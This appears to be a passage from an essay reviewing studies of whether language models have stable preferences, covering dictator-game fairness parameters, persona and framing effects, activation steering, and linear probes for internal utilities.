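The models' explanations suggest that the high values of α could have causes other than a concern for fairness. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40 per cent by saying that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Acceptance is a reason to be generous in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in this game a refusal would give Phi 4 all the money. Its offer could come from a concern for fairness, a memory of published experiments or a misunderstanding of the rules, and α would be the same in each case. This is a realistic version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

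The fitted aversion also depends heavily on the model's role. Llama 4 Scout recommended an offer of about 1 per cent when advising Player A but offered about 45 per cent when playing as A, so a single α for both roles would describe neither very well.

Cook and colleagues then tried to shift the offers in three ways. First, they disguised the game as a currency trade, in which a trader may offer a buyer a discount but receives the full price if the buyer refuses. The payoffs are the same, but most models' offers moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models' offers reached it. This shows that α isn't a general attitude to unequal payoffs. The models aren't necessarily inconsistent, because the disguise changed the social situation too. For example, a person might gladly share a windfall with a stranger but see no reason to give a bank a discount.

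The models were also asked to adopt one of 60 personas, such as a secretary or an accountant. Differences between personas explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but no more than 6 per cent for the other models in that comparison. The others mostly kept offering similar amounts and changed their justification. As an accountant, Mistral Small 3.1 offered 45 per cent and said this was consistent with the accountant's professional values. A fitted preference can thus be stable under one kind of change but not another, so a researcher who tested only personas would have overestimated its stability.

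The preferences were less orderly in a job-search task. A worker receives a daily unemployment benefit and decides whether to accept a permanent job at a given wage or wait for a better offer. The lowest wage the worker accepts indicates how patient they are. But nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit, which no degree of patience can justify, because refusing would have paid more that day and left open the chance of a better job. The Phi 4 reasoning models made this mistake more often than the ordinary version. Fitting a patience parameter to such choices requires a large allowance for error, which makes the parameter weaker evidence of any stable priority.

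### What evidence from inside the model adds

Cook and colleagues' third method was to change the models' activations directly. They wrote pairs of prompts about the currency trade that differed only in a few words, such as a description of the model as "a fair and equitable agent" or "a rationally optimizing agent". For each pair, they subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's. The result is a control vector, a direction in the network's activations that separates the two descriptions. They then added multiples of the vector to the activations while the model played the game.

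Steering with the vector towards self-interest moved offers in the original dictator game towards zero, and steering the opposite way moved them towards an equal split. Even Gemma 3 made fairly equal offers when steered very strongly towards equality. The vector came from the currency trade, where the shifts were generally slight, but it had considerable effects in the dictator game, so it had captured more than the vocabulary of one scenario.

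Adding the vector provides causal evidence that choices alone can't, because the prompt stays the same and only the internal state changes. But the vector came from instructions to be fair or self-interested, so adding it may have the same effect as giving the instruction. The result shows that the model can represent fairness and act on that representation, but not that the same representation produced the equal splits when nobody intervened. Removing the vector's direction from the activations in an ordinary game would be more informative. If the equal splits persisted, something else must be able to produce them.

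Mazeika and colleagues looked for an existing representation instead. They gave each model one outcome at a time and trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict that outcome's utility. For larger models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices did. The activations therefore contained information about the ranking before the model had anything to compare, which is some evidence against the idea that it produces each answer from scratch.

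But a probe can find information that the model never uses. It could predict the utilities from a general representation of how pleasant or harmful an event is, which a model needs just to understand a news story. Mazeika and colleagues describe the probe results as direct evidence of internal utilities, but Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use requires the model's decisions to depend on those utilities.

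The two methods therefore complement each other. One could change an outcome's position along the direction found by Mazeika and colleagues' probe and see whether the model's choices shift by the amount that the fitted utilities predict. If the same change also affected the model's advice or the quality of its writing, it would be much harder to dismiss the utility as just a summary of answers to one kind of question. A model that passed these tests could still differ from a human chooser in many ways, but its fitted utilities would correspond to something the model uses to make decisions.
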